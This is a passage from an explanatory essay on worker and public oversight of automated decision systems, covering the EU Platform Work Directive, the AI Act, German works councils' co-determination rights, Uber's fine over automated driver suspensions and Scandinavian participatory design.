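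However, outside groups have trouble lasting. Many rely on foundation grants, and once-praised tools such as UberCheats, a browser extension for checking couriers' pay, have disappeared. This is a serious weakness because the method needs reports over a long period. If the agency retrains its score every year, last year's audit may describe a score that no longer exists.

### Who has to act on a finding

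OpenAI could restore its old model within days because it controlled the model and wanted the complaints to stop. Other companies have been less forthcoming. In 2020 and 2021 the Mozilla Foundation used a browser extension to collect reports of YouTube videos that people regretted watching. It found that YouTube's recommendations accounted for a disproportionate share of these videos, and that people who didn't speak English fared worst. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm as a result. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that a developer may have no duty to fix a problem even after an audit finds it.

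Once Article 26 of the AI Act applies, a well-supported pattern of reports should trigger the agency's duty to suspend a risky system, which would make the reports hard to ignore. According to EdLaw's copy of the Act, breaches of Article 26 can lead to fines of up to €15 million. Article 86 is not among the provisions listed for these fines, so the penalty for refusing an explanation depends on national law. Each member state also decides whether, and to what extent, its public authorities can be fined.

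Equality bodies and other public defenders of fundamental rights may be more useful to the cleaner than the fines. Under the amended Article 77 of the European Union's regulation, they can obtain documents about a system through the market surveillance authority, which must request them from the provider or deployer where necessary. A claimants' organisation cannot obtain documents this way, but it could take its 50 reports to an equality body that can. Even with the documents, the equality body may not be able to answer the question about reporting rates unless somebody has checked a random sample.

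Dai and colleagues liken reporting to the consent of the governed, which people should be able to withdraw as well as give. The comparison holds only if enough reports can stop a system. A council could arrange this when it approves the fraud score by requiring the agency, after an alarm at β = 2 for any group, to recheck a random sample within a month and release that group's held payments in the meantime. The agency would make some overpayments whenever the alarm turned out to reflect unequal reporting, but it could not decide after seeing the result that the evidence was too weak to act on.

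Correcting the score would not undo its earlier mistakes. In the unequal-errors case, the score wrongly flagged 200 people, and only 50 of them reported it. If the agency reopens only those 50 files, it will miss 150 people, including 60 with irregular incomes. The agency knows whose payments it held, so it can review every file the faulty version flagged and pay what it owes without waiting for complaints.

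## Oversight by workers and their representatives

A claimants' organisation that wants to check the fraud score has to recruit its own members and has no right to the agency's figures. Employees often start from a stronger position. In many European companies they elect representatives, whom the employer must tell about important changes at work. In Germany, the employer also needs the representatives' agreement before introducing software that could monitor staff.

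Suppose a delivery company has 400 couriers and software that suspends anyone with too many late deliveries. Over two years it suspends 30 of the 300 couriers who work days (10%) and 30 of the 100 who work nights (30%). The night couriers know they are late more often because restaurants have fewer cooks after ten and the food isn't ready on time. A manager who looks at one suspended courier's record sees only that she was often late. The couriers' representatives may suspect a pattern, but they need the company's data to prove it and some power to make the company change the rule.

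### What the Platform Work Directive requires

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, covers companies that organise paid work through an app or website and use automated systems to monitor people or make decisions about them. It applies even if the software only supports a decision, so a company can't avoid the directive by adding a manager who merely confirms what the software decides, as it might try to do under Article 22 of the GDPR.

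Article 10 requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. The company must employ enough people with the training and authority to oversee the system and override it, and may not dismiss or discipline them for doing that job. The EDPS recommends the same protection for all overseers, but Article 26 of the AI Act doesn't include it.

A human decision in each case would not by itself help the night couriers, but Article 10 also requires the company to evaluate, at least every two years and with workers' representatives involved, how the system's individual decisions affect people. That evaluation could reveal the gap between 10% and 30% if somebody thinks to compare nights with days. Representatives who talk to couriers are more likely to think of this than an engineer is.

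If the company finds a high risk of discrimination, or decisions that have infringed somebody's rights, it must take steps to prevent such decisions in future, which may mean changing the software or no longer using it. This duty might not help the night couriers, because working nights is not a characteristic that discrimination law protects. The company could accept the figures and keep its rule, unless the night couriers came disproportionately from a protected group, such as an ethnic minority.

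Under Article 11, a company that suspends a courier must give her written reasons no later than the day the suspension starts, and a contact person she can discuss it with. If she asks for a review, the company must send her a substantiated written answer within two weeks. Her representatives can make the request for her where national law allows. If the company has infringed her rights, it must correct the decision or, if it can't, compensate her.

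Mistakes of this kind may be common. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) cites a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those, or roughly one respondent in seven, were later cleared of wrongdoing.

### What representatives can see beforehand

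Representatives can gain the most from Articles 8, 9 and 13, which apply before the software suspends anybody. The company must tell them the main parameters the system uses, the weight of each, and the grounds for suspending accounts. It must do so before it starts using the system, before it makes changes that affect working conditions, and whenever they ask.

In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that Deliveroo had unlawfully penalised workers by using software that cut their access to shifts after they missed work, even because of illness or a strike. Worker representatives who knew the software's parameters could have challenged this rule before anyone lost a shift.

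When the company writes its data protection impact assessment, it must seek the views of workers and their representatives and give the representatives the result. The GDPR requires companies to seek such views only "where appropriate", a qualifier the directive drops.

The company must also consult representatives about decisions likely to introduce an automated system or substantially change its use. The representatives may bring an expert of their own choice where they need one, and a company with more than 250 workers in the country must pay for the expert, as long as the cost is proportionate. Whether a company meets this threshold depends on who counts as a worker. If 160 of the 400 couriers were genuinely self-employed, only 240 would count, and the representatives would have to fund the expert themselves.

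All this is still consultation, so the company can go ahead over the representatives' objections. But the representatives can take the company to court if it breaks the rules, and the court can order it to disclose evidence, including confidential information. The maximum fine for breaches of the rules on algorithms that concern data protection is the same as under the GDPR.

### Four countries met the deadline

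Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had implemented parts of it, while Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that had not published a draft.

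A directive generally binds a private company only through national law, so most couriers in the other 23 countries cannot yet insist on its two-week review or its evaluation. Governments that are late risk fines from the Court of Justice. *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026) reports that trade unions also worry about some countries' plans to weaken existing labour laws. The directive forbids governments from using it to justify reducing workers' existing protection.

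### The AI Act and German works councils

Article 26(7) of the AI Act only requires employers to inform workers' representatives and affected workers "that they will be subject to" a high-risk system before using it at work (SpringLex, 2024). The duty applies to employment systems from 2 December 2027. The law firm Freshfields considers it unclear whether the paragraph creates a duty of its own. If it doesn't, representatives will depend on whatever information rights they have elsewhere. The European Commission's *Recital 92* confirms that existing duties to inform and consult workers continue to apply.

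High-risk uses of AI at work include allocating tasks, monitoring performance and supporting dismissals (Thomson Reuters, 2026). The delivery company's software might still fall outside the Act, because a program that only counts late deliveries may not be AI. The directive covers the software either way.

Section 87 of Germany's Works Constitution Act gives works councils, which employees elect to deal with their employer, a right of co-determination over technology for monitoring staff. The employer must reach agreement with the council before introducing such technology, according to an article on Mondaq. The Federal Labour Court applies the rule to any technology suitable for monitoring, whatever the employer intends. The law firm Noerr's *Can the works council act as an employer?* describes the council's right as one of defence, which gives it a say in the form of monitoring once the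 employer has decided to introduce it.

The council cannot block a system for ever, although people often call this power a veto. If the two sides disagree, either can take the dispute to a conciliation committee, whose procedure is set out in the English translation of the Act by juris. Each side appoints the same number of members, and they agree on an independent chair or let the labour court choose one. The members vote first without the chair. If they tie, they discuss the matter again and hold a second vote that includes the chair, whose vote decides the outcome if the members are still evenly split. The committee's decision takes the place of an agreement between the two sides.

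If the night couriers were employees in Germany with a works council, the council could refuse to agree until the company stopped counting delays that began in the restaurant. It would have to persuade the company or, failing that, the chair, but it would not have to prove discrimination.

| | AI Act, Article 26(7) | Platform Work Directive | German works council |
|---|---|---|---|
| What representatives can see | That the employer will use the system | Its main parameters and their weight, the grounds for suspension, the impact assessment and the evaluation | Information the council needs for its work |
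| What they can demand | Nothing more | Consultation, involvement in the evaluation, and review of a suspension where national law allows | Negotiation over the system's introduction and use |
| What they can stop | Nothing | Nothing directly, though they can go to court over a breach | The system's introduction, until both sides agree or the committee decides |
| When it applies | From 2 December 2027 for employment systems | Once national law is in place; the deadline was 2 December 2026 | Now |

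### Uber's automatic suspensions

A dispute decided in 2026 shows how drivers fared without these procedures. In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights association, complained to the country's data protection authority, CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. Uber's software had been suspending drivers for suspected fraud, and suspending or permanently removing drivers with low customer ratings.

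The Dutch authority led the investigation because Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam. In August 2026 it fined the company almost €825 million after finding that no human intervened in these decisions, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). The same complaint had already led to fines of €10 million for failing to inform drivers and €290 million for transferring their data outside the EU.

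Uber's practice has changed since the complaint. The company says that people now review suspensions, drivers can contest them, and software alone no longer removes anyone permanently (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*). Uber is appealing the fine and told the Associated Press that the authority had examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago" (ABC News, 2026, *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts*).

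The violations ended in 2022, two years after the complaint. The drivers' representatives may well have helped to end them, though Uber could have had other reasons for stopping. The association clearly turned more than 170 separate grievances into a case that a regulator pursued for six years. For a driver who lost her income in 2020, that was far too slow. The directive's two-week deadline would have helped her more than the fine did, if she had received an honest review.

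### Scandinavian unions and the design of computers

Workers' influence over technology has a longer history in Scandinavia. During the 1970s, trade unions there worked with researchers on computer systems for factories, offices and hospitals. The unions feared that employers would use computers to replace skilled workers or reduce them to minding machines. The projects led to participatory design, in which the people who will use a system help to design it. Elmqvist and colleagues recount that designers learned how the work was done while workers learned what the technology could do, and that both tried to build tools that a skilled person controls.

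The unions' strength mattered as much as the workshops, because an employer who disliked what workers proposed at a design meeting still had to deal with their union afterwards. In Norway, the main union and employers' federations signed a national agreement in 1975 that gave workers a right to information about planned computer systems and let them elect representatives to handle the subject.

Participatory design has since spread to places where participants have no such backing. Developers can easily copy the workshops, but they can't supply a union to support the participants. Elmqvist and colleagues cite an analysis that applied Arnstein's ladder to recent research on participatory AI and found that most projects informed or consulted people instead of sharing power with them.

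### Cost and delay

German employers complain that co-determination delays ordinary software projects. GÖRG's *IT co-determination updates* says companies are frequently thwarted in such projects, partly because the courts interpret the law broadly. Luther, another law firm, says that some works councils obstruct projects just to exercise their rights. SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, reports that the Federal Labour Court held that an employer needed the council's consent to record working hours in an Excel spreadsheet. The employer also pays for the conciliation committee.

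The union IG Metall says employees' greatest fear about a "robot colleague" is that it will monitor them while it helps them. The union therefore wants works councils to use co-determination to rule out monitoring of performance and behaviour from the start. An employer who wants only the robot's help gives up little by agreeing to this. Elmqvist and colleagues add a practical argument from Scandinavia, where having influence over how employers introduced new technology made workers less resistant to it.

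The employers are right that the rule is too broad, since a spreadsheet of working hours should not need the same procedure as software that can end someone's employment. Their case about delay is harder to assess, because neither law firm measures how long projects wait or how many fail. Some of the delay is avoidable. German law lets the two sides set up a standing conciliation committee, and they could agree general terms for routine software and keep negotiations for systems that score or rank people. The directive limits costs by letting governments restrict how often representatives may ask for an expert.

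### Who has no representative

About 43 million people in the EU work through platforms, which typically treat them as self-employed. Where platform workers have no representatives, the company must tell them directly about a planned system, but it has nobody to consult. Representatives of the genuinely self-employed can receive information and request reviews, but only to protect personal data, and they have no right to be consulted or to take part in the evaluation every two years.

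The directive is meant to shrink this group by presuming that people are employees if the facts show that the platform directs and controls them. It also requires platforms to give workers a private channel for contacting each other and their representatives, which could help couriers organise even if they never meet.

Subcontracting creates another gap. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) discusses how it can leave riders in German food delivery without a clear employer. A works council at a subcontractor may be negotiating with a firm that has no control over the app. The Bundesrat, which represents Germany's states, has suggested requiring platforms to employ their workers directly.

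Even strong workers' representatives speak only for workers. A passenger who reports a dangerous driver wants the company to suspend him at once, while the driver's union will want evidence first. Both demands are reasonable, but only the driver has a representative with rights under the directive.

The same conflict could arise over the fraud score. Suppose a private contractor in Germany checked benefit claims for the city and planted wrong scores in the files to see how many its caseworkers caught. Recording each caseworker's misses would count as performance monitoring, so the works council would have a say. It might insist that the contractor record only totals for the whole office. The city would still learn how well its human oversight worked, and no caseworker would have to fear losing her job over a bad week. Claimants, who have no seat on the works council, might prefer that the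 contractor identify and retrain the caseworkers who miss the most errors.
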